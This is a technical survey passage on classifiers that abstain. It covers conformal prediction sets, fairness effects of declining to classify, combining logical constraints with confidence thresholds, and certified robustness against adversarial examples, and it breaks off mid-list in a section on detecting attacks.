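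Training a model to imitate correct decisions could damage the same problem-solving ability the model was supposed to judge. Models trained only on the labels "solve" and "delegate" kept, on average, 33.7% of their original performance in mathematics and 19.9% in science. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded each correct decision, preserved performance almost completely. It also produced the best decisions in mathematics for all six models. In science, it was best for three models, tied with another method for two and did worse than other methods for one.

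A model can attempt about the right number of problems but pick the wrong ones. One version of Qwen3-4B, trained on explanations from a stronger model, chose to solve 82.4% of the mathematics problems, close to the 81.8% it was able to solve. But only 79.0% of its decisions about whether to solve a problem were correct, so it would have done better by always choosing to solve. The version trained by reinforcement learning made the correct decision 87.8% of the time.

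### Unequal effects across groups

A model can meet a limit on its average error rate and still have a much higher error rate in one group of inputs. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, grouped exam questions by topic and difficulty. When they changed the mix of groups, a single threshold exceeded the error limit in up to 47% of trials. Separate thresholds for the groups eliminated these failures for two of three models on one exam, but reduced coverage by 22 to 37 points. On a harder exam, some models declined every question.

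Abstention can widen the gap in error rates between groups of people even as it raises overall accuracy. Suppose a classifier predicts whether people have a high income, and consider 100 high earners from each of two groups. In the first group, it is wrong about 20 people, all with low confidence. In the second, it is wrong about 40 people, all with high confidence, and right about the other 60, 30 of them with low confidence. If the classifier declines all the low-confidence cases, its error rate falls from 20% to zero in the first group but rises from 40% to 57% in the second.

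Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, found this pattern in American income data. They let a classifier decline about 20% of cases based on its confidence. Among the people it still classified, the share of high earners wrongly labelled as low earners fell for white men but rose for other groups. The difference between white men and black women reached 40 percentage points. Lenders and colleagues do not report how often the classifier declined to classify people in each group, which would matter to people who must wait for a human decision.

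Their alternative, IFAC, checks each prediction for unfairness as well as uncertainty. It first looks for patterns in the classifier's predictions, such as low incomes predicted much more often for black women than for others in the same job and age range. If a prediction fits such a pattern, IFAC finds the ten most similar people in a reference group, here white men, and the ten most similar outside it. It marks the prediction as unfair if the shares with high incomes in these two sets differ by more than 30 percentage points.

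| Result of the checks | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | answer | decline |
| Unfair | decline | reverse the prediction |

In the main tests, IFAC could use all its allowed refusals on unfair predictions before reversing any. It cut the largest difference between groups from 40 points to 20. For one type of classifier, overall accuracy was 78% without abstention, 83% with ordinary abstention and 80% with IFAC. The effect was smaller on a second dataset, on whether criminal defendants would reoffend.

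IFAC also shows a reviewer why it declined an input. It declined to label two black women in management as low earners because most of the similar white men had high incomes. Many of the men compared with the first woman had more education and worked longer hours, so a reviewer might keep the prediction. The men compared with the second woman had the same education and hours as she did, which gives the reviewer grounds to overturn the prediction. Lenders et al. have not yet tested whether reviewers use the explanations in this way.

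## What does it mean when a set of plausible labels comes out empty?

A classifier that is unsure of a single label can return a set of plausible labels. Conformal prediction, a method developed by Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer, builds these sets so that they include the true label with a probability the user chooses. Some of these sets are empty. An empty set may mean that the input resembles no known class, but often it means only that the user allowed more errors than the classifier would otherwise make.

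### Building a prediction set

The method starts with a score for how poorly a label fits an input. In a common version, which Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2025) describe in *Learning Conformal Abstention Policies for Adaptive Risk Management*, the score of label y at input x is

s(x, y) = 1 − p(y | x)

where p(y | x) is the softmax probability. The engineer takes n labelled examples that the classifier has not trained on, calculates the score of each true label, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. If α is the error rate the user allows, the cut-off q is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The prediction set for a new input contains every label with s(x, y) ≤ q.

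Suppose the courier holds back 19 past parcels and allows a 20% error rate. Since (19 + 1) × 0.8 = 16, the cut-off is the 16th lowest score. If that score is 0.55, a route enters the set when its softmax probability is at least 45%. If the courier allows only a 5% error rate, the cut-off is the 19th lowest score. If that score is 0.78, the minimum probability falls to 22%.

| Softmax probabilities for air, road, sea | Set with 20% errors allowed | Set with 5% errors allowed |
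|---|---|---|
| 48%, 47%, 5% | air, road | air, road |
| 79%, 20%, 1% | air | air |
| 40%, 35%, 25% | none | air, road, sea |

If a new parcel comes from the same population as the 19, the score of its true route is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all 20 scores are sorted. It has a 16/20, or 80%, chance of falling in the first 16 places, in which case the set contains the true route. This guarantee holds even if the softmax probabilities are wrong, although poor ones make the sets less useful.

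"Coverage" here means the share of sets that contain the true label, not the share of inputs that a selective classifier answers.

With 20% errors allowed, the set for the last parcel in the table is empty because no route reaches 45%. This is odd, since a set of all three would seem natural when no route stands out.

### Spending an error allowance

An empty set always counts as an error, because it cannot contain the true label. With two classes, a set containing both labels is always right. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, use these two facts to work out the error rate of the single-label answers:

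error rate of single labels = (α − share of empty sets) / share of single-label sets

Suppose a machine that tells 1s from 7s processes 1,000 digits with α = 0.10. It returns 40 empty sets, 160 sets with both labels and 800 single labels. About 100 of the sets should be wrong, including the 40 empty ones, so about 60 of the 800 single labels are wrong, or 7.5%. This calculation doesn't require looking at any true labels. The formula is exact only when the machine receives each true label before making the next prediction, and it needs an adjustment when the calibration sample is fixed.

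If a classifier is more accurate than the user requires, it uses up the rest of its error allowance by returning empty sets, which count as errors. For example, a classifier that would misread 5% of digits when forced to answer, but has an allowance of 20%, will return many empty sets. *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (2018) points out that if 20% of sets are empty and the allowance is 20%, most of the remaining answers must be correct. *Conformal Bayesian Computation* (2021) reports a similar result on breast cancer data, where almost 19% of sets were empty, none contained both labels and very few single labels were wrong.

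*Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman, 2016) shows why, when two classes have cut-offs t₁ and t₂ on their true probabilities, the same cut-offs can't produce both empty sets and sets containing both labels. An empty set requires both probabilities to be below their cut-offs. Because the probabilities add up to 1, this is possible only if t₁ + t₂ is more than 1, whereas a set with both labels requires t₁ + t₂ to be at most 1.

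If both cut-offs are 60%, the set is empty when each class has a probability between 40% and 60%. These inputs are the most ambiguous, but they may still be familiar. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues treat an empty set as novelty rejection (declining an unfamiliar input) and a set with both labels as ambiguity rejection. That interpretation doesn't hold for scores based on class probabilities. It better suits a score used in one of their experiments, which measures the distance to the nearest known example of the class.

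A set can be empty even when the classifier's top class is correct. In three tests on molecules, *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty* (2026) found that 2.3% to 5.3% of sets were empty. Adding the classifier's top class to each empty set raised the share of sets containing the true label by 2.3 to 5.1 percentage points, so the added class was correct more than nine times in ten.

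Sadinle and colleagues offer two ways to remove empty sets. An engineer can fill them with the answer of an ordinary classifier, which is quick but may hide real ambiguity. Or they can lower the cut-offs a little at a time, each time for the class where doing so adds the fewest extra labels, until every input has at least one label. In an example with three classes, the second method lowered one cut-off from 0.99 to 0.206 and left an average of only 1.028 labels per set.

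### Recognising an unfamiliar input

Scores based on class probabilities don't reliably produce an empty set for unfamiliar inputs. *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (2026) tested a classifier of astronomical spectra on types of objects that were not among its classes. With a 20% error rate allowed, 40% of these spectra got an empty set. With 10% allowed, 77.5% got exactly one label, which was necessarily wrong. With 5% allowed, the sets grew to an average of 1.82 labels.

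Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman (2019), in *Cautious Deep Learning*, change the score. They estimate p(x | y), which measures how typical the input is of class y, and return

C(x) = {y : p(x | y) ≥ t_y}

Each threshold t_y is set so that a share 1 − α of held-out examples of class y pass. Each class has its own test, so an input can fail all of them. The usual p(y | x) divides by how common the input is overall, which is why a classifier using Chow's rule labeled a smudge as a 7 with high confidence.

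The top strokes of 1s and 7s follow bell curves centred at −1 and +1. With α = 0.05, the test for 1s accepts strokes from −2.96 to 0.96, and the test for 7s accepts strokes from −0.96 to 2.96. With α = 0.5, the test for 1s accepts only strokes from −1.67 to −0.33, and the test for 7s only those from 0.33 to 1.67.

| Top stroke | Set with α = 0.05 | Set with α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (could be either digit) | 1, 7 | none |
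| 1.5 (an ordinary 7) | 7 | 7 |
| 10 (a smudge) | none | none |

With the strict limit, the ambiguous digit gets two labels and the smudge gets none. The loose limit gives both an empty set, so even this score separates the two kinds of doubt only when α is small enough.

Hechtlinger and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A trained network turned each image into 2,048 numbers, and a separate density estimate for each class measured how typical those numbers were of that class. When the method was required to include the true label in half the sets, the sets held 2.7 labels on average and 25.2% were empty.

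They then tried images that belong to none of the classes:

- All 100 images of random noise got an empty set with α = 0.01. An ordinary network's leading guess, "kite", averaged only 8%, so a simple confidence threshold would have rejected them too.
- All 11 paintings by Jackson Pollock got an empty set with α = 0.5. The ordinary network gave more than 50% to some class, such as "ant" or "poncho", for seven of them.
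- A photograph of Muhammad Ali standing over Sonny Liston got an empty set only once α reached 0.55. An engineer who wanted 90% of sets to contain the true label would have received at least one wrong label for it.

The paintings are the best evidence of the three, because the ordinary network was often confident about them and only a quarter of normal photographs got an empty set at a similar setting.

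Hechtlinger and colleagues also altered 200 correctly classified photographs to fool a network. Untargeted attacks aim for any wrong class and change the image as little as possible, while targeted attacks aim for a particular class. The table gives the share of sets containing each label.

| Attack | True label, 50% target | Attacker's label, 50% target | True label, 75% target | Attacker's label, 75% target |
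|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool (untargeted) | 51.0% | 38.5% | 77.0% | 68.0% |
| FGSM (untargeted) | 49.5% | 37.5% | 75.0% | 72.0% |
| L-BFGS-B (targeted) | 0.0% | 1.5% | 8.0% | 13.5% |
| PGD (targeted) | 10.5% | 9.5% | 43.0% | 25.5% |

After an untargeted attack, the sets included the true label about as often as the coverage target required, but they often included the wrong label too. Targeted attacks mostly produced empty sets when the coverage target was 50%. At 75%, a quarter of the sets still included the label chosen by a PGD attacker.

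The method can leave many familiar inputs without a label. In one test, a network that classified celebrity photographs as male or female was right 96.3% of the time. On new photographs from the same collection, the share of empty sets was roughly α, and almost every error was an empty set rather than a wrong label. With α = 0.2, about a fifth of ordinary photographs would therefore get no label. On a second collection with more varied poses, the network's accuracy fell to 57.7%. The prediction sets could still avoid most wrong labels, but only by leaving many photographs unlabeled.

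The meaning of an empty set depends on how labels are scored, because other systems signal an unfamiliar input with a large set instead. Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, compare two images that a network classified with softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.998. The network was right about one, but ranked the true class of the other 27th. The logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits differed clearly between them, at 32.49 and 14.08. The researchers multiply each label's score by a factor that shrinks as this quantity falls, so more labels pass the cut-off when an input is unfamiliar.

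### A separate error limit for each class

A medical test may need one limit on missed illness and another on false alarms. Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026), in *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, look for the classifier that meets both limits and abstains least. They choose a region of inputs C₀ for class 0 and another, C₁, for class 1, and abstain where the regions overlap. The problem is to

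minimise Pr(x in both C₀ and C₁)

subject to Pr(x not in C₀ | class 0) ≤ α₀ and Pr(x not in C₁ | class 1) ≤ α₁

The bell curves show why meeting both limits may require abstention. A single boundary at the midpoint misreads 15.9% of each digit. Moving it until only 5% of 1s are misread raises the error on 7s to 36%. To keep both errors at 5%, the region for 1s must extend up to 0.645 and the region for 7s down to −0.645. The machine then abstains where the regions overlap, on 31% of digits. The limits count errors as a share of all members of a class, so the error rate among answered digits is higher, about 7%.

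With an error limit of 20% for each class, the regions no longer meet, and the strokes in the gap belong to neither. Their label sets are empty, again because the limit is generous. Kalan and colleagues assign such inputs to class 0, which keeps errors within the limits, so their classifier abstains only when both labels fit. Sadinle and colleagues criticise filling the gap with an arbitrary class, because the inputs there may be truly ambiguous.

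Lei (2014), in *Classification with confidence*, had already found the best regions when the class probabilities are known. In practice, Lei's method estimates the probabilities and applies a cut-off for each class. Kalan and colleagues instead train the two regions directly to overlap as little as possible. For a family of rules with complexity d (its VC dimension) and n training examples, they prove that the abstention rate exceeds the best achievable by at most about √(d/n), ignoring constants and logarithms, so quadrupling the data halves this bound. No method can do much better in the worst case.

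Under this result, the errors can exceed their limits by a small amount that shrinks as the data grow. An example shows why some leeway is necessary. Suppose class 0 has 95% of its probability at point b and 5% at point a, while class 1 has 5% at b and 95% at a. Assigning b to class 0 and a to class 1 gives errors of exactly 5% with no abstention. If both errors must be strictly below 5%, each class's region has to include both points, so the classifier abstains on everything.

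To train neural networks, Kalan and colleagues replace the overlap with a smoother penalty that either adds or multiplies the two regions' losses. The product is harder to optimise but follows the overlap more closely. The table gives the average abstention rate over ten runs with both limits at 5%, and the errors for the product version.

| Data | Lei's method | Sum | Product | Errors with product (class 0, class 1) |
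|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal disorders | 35.1% | 30.9% | 25.9% | 4.7%, 5.4% |
| Telescope signals | 59.7% | 51.1% | 43.3% | 4.2%, 4.9% |
| Brain signals, one person | 22.9% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 6.6%, 4.0% |
| Vowel sounds | 56.1% | 52.9% | 44.8% | 5.5%, 4.8% |
| Motor faults | 28.3% | 6.4% | 1.7% | 4.4%, 5.4% |
| Artificial data | 60.4% | 50.6% | 40.9% | 6.1%, 5.2% |

The product version exceeded at least one limit in five of the six tests, so it may have abstained less partly because it made more errors. The sum version gives clearer evidence, because on the vowel sounds and the artificial data it abstained less than Lei's method and also made fewer errors in both classes. The large difference on brain signals is less certain, because the results of Lei's method varied greatly between runs.

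### No plausible label and no permitted output

An empty prediction set has the same form as the empty set of permitted outputs that makes a safety wrapper return ⊥:

- plausible labels: {y : s(x, y) ≤ q}
- permitted outputs: {y : Φ(x, y)}

Unlike the constraints Φ, which involve no estimate or average, the cut-off q is an estimate. Another 19 parcels, or a different α, could put a label into a set that was empty. The 80% guarantee is also an average over parcels, so the rate could be much lower for a rare type of parcel. Sadinle and colleagues cite a proof that, for continuous inputs, the only way to guarantee the rate at every input and for every distribution is to return all the labels.

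Conformal prediction and safety wrappers also count errors in opposite ways. Conformal prediction counts every empty set as a mistake, so a method that always returned one would fail the guarantee, while a method that always returned every label would trivially satisfy it. A safety wrapper can trivially satisfy its guarantee by always abstaining, because ⊥ counts as safe.

In the molecule tests, filling the empty sets with the top class usually gave the right answer. With the next-day batteries, every route breaks a rule, even if the prediction set contains only air and every past parcel of that kind went by air.

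## Can one system abstain both for conflicting constraints and for doubt?

A system can abstain for both reasons, but it must then give up strict forewarning, which allows ⊥ only where the constraints are unsatisfiable. The main argument for giving it up is that an answer can satisfy the constraints and still be very unlikely.

An undated box of batteries must not go by air. Suppose the courier's network gives air a probability of 96%, road 3% and sea 1%, and that the firm's dispatchers would in fact choose each route that often. Road and sea are both permitted, so under forewarning the wrapper must pick one of them. Road is the better choice, but it will be wrong 97 times in 100, and the clerk who receives the answer "road" gets no sign of this.

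### A rule that covers both cases

Neither Leino and colleagues nor Franc and colleagues give a rule for this situation, but one follows from combining their definitions. Let A(x) be the set of classes that some safe output ranks first:

A(x) = {k : ∃y. Φ(x, y) ∧ argmax y = k}

Let p(j | x) be the probability that class j is correct, and ℓ(j, k) the cost of answering k when j is correct. The expected cost of answering k is then

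r_k(x) = Σ_j p(j | x) · ℓ(j, k)

If declining costs d, the combined rule is

- if A(x) is empty, decline
- otherwise, find the class k in A(x) with the lowest r_k(x), answer k if r_k(x) ≤ d, and decline if r_k(x) > d

This is Chow's rule restricted to the permitted classes, and it is optimal for the same reason. If every error has a loss of 1, the system answers only when the most likely permitted class has a probability of at least 1 − d. With d = 0.2, road would need a probability of at least 80% but has 3%, so the system abstains.

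Constraints can make declining worthwhile even when d, the penalty for declining, is high. With three classes and no constraints, declining never reduces the expected loss once d exceeds two thirds. For the batteries, the best permitted answer has an expected loss of 0.97, so the system should decline even at d = 0.9.

When d is at least 1, the combined rule never abstains while a permitted class exists, because no answer has an expected loss above 1. It therefore abstains on exactly the inputs where forewarning requires it. The choice between the two rules depends on whether abstaining is at least as bad as a mistake. If it is, forewarning is the right policy.

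### Rules that state facts

The battery rule limits what is allowed, so air can be the dispatchers' choice and still be forbidden. Other rules are facts about the correct answer. Suppose a machine gives the first digit of a postcode a 96% chance of being a 7, 3% of being a 1 and 1% of being a 9, but no postcode in the country starts with 7. The machine can rule out the 7 and divide the remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.04, which raises the 1 to 75% and the 9 to 25%. At d = 0.2 the machine still declines, but only narrowly.

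This distinction can change whether the system should answer. If the probabilities were 50%, 49% and 1%, ruling out the first option would raise the probability of a 1 from 49% to 98%, and the machine should answer. A courier with the same probabilities for air, road and sea should decline, because road would still match the dispatchers' choice only 49% of the time.

Rescaling also relies on the network's small probabilities. A network that gives 96% to an impossible digit has made a serious mistake, perhaps because the camera photographed the wrong line of the address. The 3-to-1 ratio between the other two digits may then mean very little.

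### Why the order of the steps matters

Adding a confidence threshold after the self-correcting layer does not produce a working combined system, because the layer reassigns the network's existing scores to different classes. The table shows the softmax probabilities for the box of batteries if the layer satisfies the rule by ranking road above air.

| Route | Before correction | After correction |
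|---|---|---|
| Air | 96% | 3% |
| Road | 3% | 96% |
| Sea | 1% | 1% |

Road now has the score that air had, so a system that applied an 80% threshold to the corrected scores would accept road as a high-confidence answer. These figures follow from the sorting procedure that Leino and colleagues describe in their appendix, although they do not discuss adding a threshold.

Applying the same threshold before the layer doesn't solve the problem, because reordering the probabilities changes neither their maximum, which is 96% in both columns, nor their entropy. The system has to keep the original scores and look up the one for the class it is about to return, which is 3% here.

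The layer may also return a permitted class when another permitted class is more likely. "Air must not rank first" is logically equivalent to "sea ranks first, or road ranks first". If the engineer writes the rule the second way, the layer tries the sea alternative first, finds no contradiction and returns sea, even though its probability was only 1%. Transparency allows this because it protects only the network's own top class.

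A combined system can avoid the problem by going through the classes from most to least probable. For each class, it adds a requirement that the class outscore all others, then checks whether the active constraints can still be satisfied. The first class to pass is the most probable permitted one, and if none passes, the constraints conflict. *A Complexity Map of Probabilistic Reasoning for Neurosymbolic Classification Techniques* (2024) describes a related method, "semantic conditioning at inference", which predicts the most probable output that satisfies the stated knowledge. That method would choose road for the batteries, but it has no test for doubt, so it would return road however low its probability.

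### Two signals instead of one

Under the combined rule, ⊥ no longer tells the operator that the constraints conflict. The undated batteries and the next-day batteries would both produce it, although the first box has two permitted routes and the second has none. Two separate symbols would preserve the information:

| Signal | When the system returns it | What could resolve the case |
|---|---|---|
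| ⊥_conflict | A(x) is empty | changing the parcel, or changing or waiving a rule |
| ⊥_doubt | A(x) is not empty, but every class in it costs more than d | more information, a better model or an expert |

Forewarning then still holds for ⊥_conflict. The system could send ⊥_conflict with a list of the clashing rules, and ⊥_doubt with the permitted classes and their original probabilities. It would also help to report when a rule has excluded the class the network rated most probable. If the network gives a forbidden route a probability of 96%, the network may be wrong, someone may have entered the parcel's contents incorrectly, or the rule may be too broad.

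A commercial product already distinguishes conflicting constraints from doubt. *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes a service that checks a language model's answers against a written policy, such as a company's rules on parental leave. Several language models translate the text into logic, and a solver compares the result with the policy. If too few of the models agree on a translation, the service reports "translation ambiguous" and supplies up to two competing readings. If the facts in the text or the rules in the policy contradict each other, it reports "impossible" and can list the rules involved. AWS recommends that users clarify the wording in the first case and look for the contradiction in the second.

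The service also returns "too complex" for inputs that exceed its capacity, and a wrapper with a time limit would need a similar result. AWS combines the findings for a text into one overall result by taking the most severe, and it ranks ambiguity as more severe than impossibility, so a program that reads only the overall result could miss a conflict.

### Filtering sets of plausible labels

Several published methods combine logical rules with conformal prediction. *Neurosymbolic Conformal Classification* (Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia, 2024) proposes two. Semantic filtering builds the prediction set from the original probabilities, then removes labels that break the rules. Semantic conditioning rescales the probabilities over the valid labels, as in the postcode example, then calibrates the cut-off on the rescaled probabilities.

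Suppose the cut-off is 45% in both cases. For the postcode digit, filtering starts with a set containing only 7, removes it and returns an empty set. Conditioning returns a set containing 1, which now has a probability of 75%. The empty set means that every plausible digit was invalid, not that the rules conflict, since 1 and 9 are both valid. The combined system would report this as doubt.

Ledaguenel and colleagues note that filtering keeps the conformal guarantee only if every true label satisfies the rules. That assumption is reasonable for facts about postcodes. If the courier's records include batteries that went by air, filtering will remove the recorded route from some sets, and the guarantee will fail.

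COCOCO, the method in *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), applies rules to two sets at once. It works with networks that first recognise parts of an input and then reason about them, for example by reading two digits and adding them. Suppose the set of plausible pairs contains (6, 7) and (4, 6), and the set of plausible sums contains 11 and 13. COCOCO deletes the pair (4, 6), because its sum, 10, is not plausible, and deletes 11, because neither pair adds up to it. Only 6 + 7 = 13 remains, and a second pass is never needed.

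On chest X-rays, this step reduced the average number of plausible symptom combinations from 5.3 to 2.9. It also reduced the share of sets containing the true combination from 91% to 83%, below the 90% target. This loss is hard to avoid because if one set omits its true answer, comparing the two sets can remove the true answer from the other. When each original set has up to a 10% chance of error, Bortolotti and colleagues guarantee only an 80% chance that each revised set contains the true answer, and less if the rules are incomplete.

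If no pair matches any plausible sum, both sets come out empty. This would also be a case of doubt, because every pair of digits has a sum and the rule of addition can never conflict with itself. At least one of the original sets must have left out the true value.

### Doubt about whether a rule applies

The combined rule assumes that the system can tell which constraints are active, but a camera may leave that uncertain. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) studies an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. A conformal predictor returns a set of positions the aircraft might be in, and the shield allows an action only if it is safe in all of them.

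Suppose the aircraft's possible positions include both the left and right edges of the taxiway. It must steer right at the left edge and left at the right edge, so no action is safe in both positions. Scarbro and colleagues call a state with no allowed action "stuck" and suggest ending autonomous control there or treating it as an early warning. Here, doubt about the position has produced what looks like a conflict of rules. A system could tell the two apart by checking each position separately. If each position has a safe action but no action is safe in all of them, a better view of the taxiway would help, but it would not help if the aircraft's actual position has no safe action.

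An implementation should treat an empty prediction set as a reason to decline. Read literally, "safe in every position in the set" is true of every action when the set has no positions, so the shield would allow every action just when the predictor had found no plausible position.

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, combine the safety rule and uncertainty about the aircraft's position in a single test. Their shield tracks the probability of each position, with a margin of error because the camera's error rates are learned from limited data. It allows an action if the probability that it is safe is at least β under every estimate within that margin. If the chance of being at the left edge is between 85% and 95%, and β is 80%, the aircraft may steer right. The earlier shield would block this whenever both edges were in the set. But the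 new shield allows some risk of breaking the rule, so a constraint that must never fail would need β = 1.

They also criticise the conformal version because its guarantee can fail when a new controller changes which positions the aircraft visits. Estimating the camera's errors separately for each position avoids that problem. Their full method is too slow for the largest models they tested, and the faster version lacks the guarantee.

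Leiva, Ngu and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models*, combine several image recognisers. Learned rules discard predictions that are probably wrong, and the system keeps as many of the rest as it can while holding contradictions below a limit. On 15 sets of simulated aerial images, its accuracy was on average 16.6% higher, in relative terms, than the best single recogniser's. But the limit can allow some contradictions, and the exact version of the method must give every object at least one class, so it cannot abstain on an object.

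### When the strict rule is the better choice

There is a good case for Forewarning in applications like collision avoidance. Expert rules are often under-specified, and whoever wrote the head-on rule presumably wanted the aircraft to turn. Even if weak left has only a 3% chance of being the advisory in the table, it may still avoid a collision, because a different turn may work nearly as well as the one in the table. With less than a second left and nobody to take over, a turn that is unlikely to match the table is probably better than no advisory.

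The strict rule also forbids a poor model from abstaining when a safe output exists. Anyone can check a ⊥ against the constraints without trusting the network, whereas a doubt threshold depends on probabilities that may be badly calibrated. Under the combined rule, a network that is unsure of everything could abstain on every input without breaking the rule.

*Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (Li, 2026) examines this problem in systems that sort security alerts. Limiting the share of all alerts that a system answers wrongly doesn't prevent it from answering very few. With a limit of 5%, a system could answer 5% of alerts, get every one wrong and still comply. Li therefore adds a minimum share of alerts that the system must answer. If that minimum is 50%, at most 10% of the answers can be wrong, and the system must answer at least 45% of all alerts correctly.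 A minimum like this would limit how often a combined system could abstain, but it wouldn't show whether any particular refusal was necessary.

The case for the combined rule is stronger where a refusal leads to an easy and competent fallback. The courier can hold a parcel for a day, a sorting office can pass an envelope to a clerk, and a clinic can often refer a scan to a specialist. In these cases, it would be hard to justify giving an answer with a 3% chance of being right merely because no rule forbids it.

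One system may need both policies. The combined rule compares costs separately at each input, so the refusal cost d can vary with the situation. An aircraft could use a low d while an intruder is distant and a pilot is on the radio link, then raise d above the cost of any error as the time for a human response runs out. After that, it would abstain only where the constraints conflict.

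## Does abstention protect a classifier from attackers, and can it be abused?

Abstention makes a classifier harder to fool, but it also lets an attacker try to cause a refusal instead of a wrong answer. Most of the research concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. In *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) mention stickers on a stop sign that made a classifier read it as a speed limit sign. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, tested a simple defence that abstains on every input within a set distance of the boundary between two classes.

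### Why some inputs must go unanswered

A classifier F is locally robust at an input x if no change of size ε or less alters its prediction:

‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⟹ F(x′) = F(x)

Certified robustness means having a proof that no attack up to a given size can change the classifier's prediction for a particular input. The proof covers every attack within that size, including ones nobody has invented, but the prediction may still be wrong.

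Suppose a classifier sends parcels of up to 13 kg by air and heavier ones by sea, and a dishonest customer can shift the reading on the scales by up to 1 kg. The prediction for a 10 kg parcel is robust because the reading can't go above 11 kg, but a 12.5 kg parcel can read as 13.5 kg and be sent by sea. Any classifier that uses both routes has a boundary between them, so local robustness cannot hold at every weight.

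Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, therefore define a property that does hold everywhere, with the help of ⊥. A classifier is globally robust if, for all x₁ and x₂,

‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ε ⟹ F(x₁) = F(x₂), or F(x₁) = ⊥, or F(x₂) = ⊥

The weight classifier can satisfy this definition by abstaining on parcels between 12.5 and 13.5 kg. With a narrower gap, two parcels less than 1 kg apart could be sent on different routes. Some abstention is therefore unavoidable, however good the classifier is. Always abstaining also satisfies the definition, just as it satisfied the safety condition on wrappers.

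### GloRo Nets

Leino, who also led the work on the self-correcting layer, and his co-authors built networks with this property and called them GloRo Nets. In a safety wrapper, ⊥ has no score. A GloRo Net gives it one, calculated from a bound on how fast the other scores can change. For each class i, the engineer finds a number K_i such that

|f_i(x₁) − f_i(x₂)| ≤ K_i · ‖x₁ − x₂‖

for every pair of inputs. Mathematicians call the smallest such number the Lipschitz constant. If j is the predicted class, the score for ⊥ is

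y_⊥ = max over i ≠ j of ( y_i + (K_i + K_j) · ε )

This assumes the worst case, in which the leading score falls and a rival's rises as far as each can. The network abstains if y_⊥ exceeds the leading score. The table applies the formula to a parcel with logits of 4.1 for air, 2.7 for road and −0.3 for sea.

| Allowed change ε | K for every class | Score for ⊥ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 3.7 | air |
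| 0.8 | 1 | 4.3 | ⊥ |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.7 | ⊥ |

Suppose the scores really change by at most 1 per unit, but the engineer can only prove a limit of 2. The network then abstains, as in the last row, although the first row shows that the prediction is robust.

Limits are often loose because engineers calculate them by multiplying together the most that each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. If three layers can each double a distance, the calculated limit is 8, but the true maximum may be much lower because one layer may shrink the direction that another stretches.

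Leino, Wang and Fredrikson prove that whenever a GloRo Net returns a class, the original network predicts the same class and is locally robust at that input. They also prove that a net built with ε/2 is globally robust at distance ε. Otherwise, it would give different classes to some pair of inputs no more than ε apart. The point halfway between them is within ε/2 of both, so local robustness would require the original network to give that point both classes.

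When the classifier outputs a class, the prediction is guaranteed to be robust. When it outputs ⊥, the input may be too close to a boundary for any proof to exist, or the limit may have been too loose to prove robustness. Forewarning, which requires a wrapper to abstain only when no safe output exists, would forbid abstaining in the second case.

Training reduces these refusals because no training example is labelled ⊥, so it penalizes the network for every abstention. This pushes the network towards scores that change slowly as the input changes. The table gives the results for three image datasets, with distances measured in a straight line between lists of pixel values.

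| Images | Allowed change | Correct | Correct and survived a standard attack | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.3 | 99.0% | 97.8% | 95.7% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.58 | 97.0% | 81.9% | 62.8% |
| Objects and animals (CIFAR-10) | 0.14 | 77.0% | 69.2% | 58.4% |
| 200 kinds of object (Tiny-Imagenet) | 0.14 | 35.5% | 32.3% | 22.4% |

A better attack might have succeeded where this one failed, so the share of images with correct, robust predictions lies between the last two columns. For CIFAR-10, up to 10.8% of the images may have had a correct, robust prediction that the network could not certify.

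Randomized smoothing, another way to certify predictions, classifies many copies of an input with random noise added and returns the most common class. Its certificates can fail with a small probability that the user chooses (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, *Robust Privacy*, 2026). The standard procedure abstains if the vote is too close. With a 1% limit on that probability, it returns ⊥ for a vote of 55 to 45, which chance could easily produce, but gives an answer for a vote of 550 to 450. Using more copies can therefore turn some abstentions into answers, but it takes longer. When Leino, Wang and Fredrikson ran both methods on the CIFAR-10 test images, smoothing took over ten hours and the GloRo Net took 0.4 seconds.

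### Is detecting an attack easier than withstanding it?

Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that noticing something is wrong with an input is closer in difficulty to classifying it correctly than it seems.

Tramèr counts a detector as robust on an example if it classifies the original input correctly and, for every altered version within distance ε, either gives the correct class or rejects. Rejecting the original counts as an error, which rules out constant abstention. From any such detector, one can build a classifier that never rejects and withstands changes of up to ε/2:

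1. Run the detector on the input. If it returns a class, return that class.
2. If it rejects, search within distance ε/2 for any input that it accepts, and return the class it gives there.

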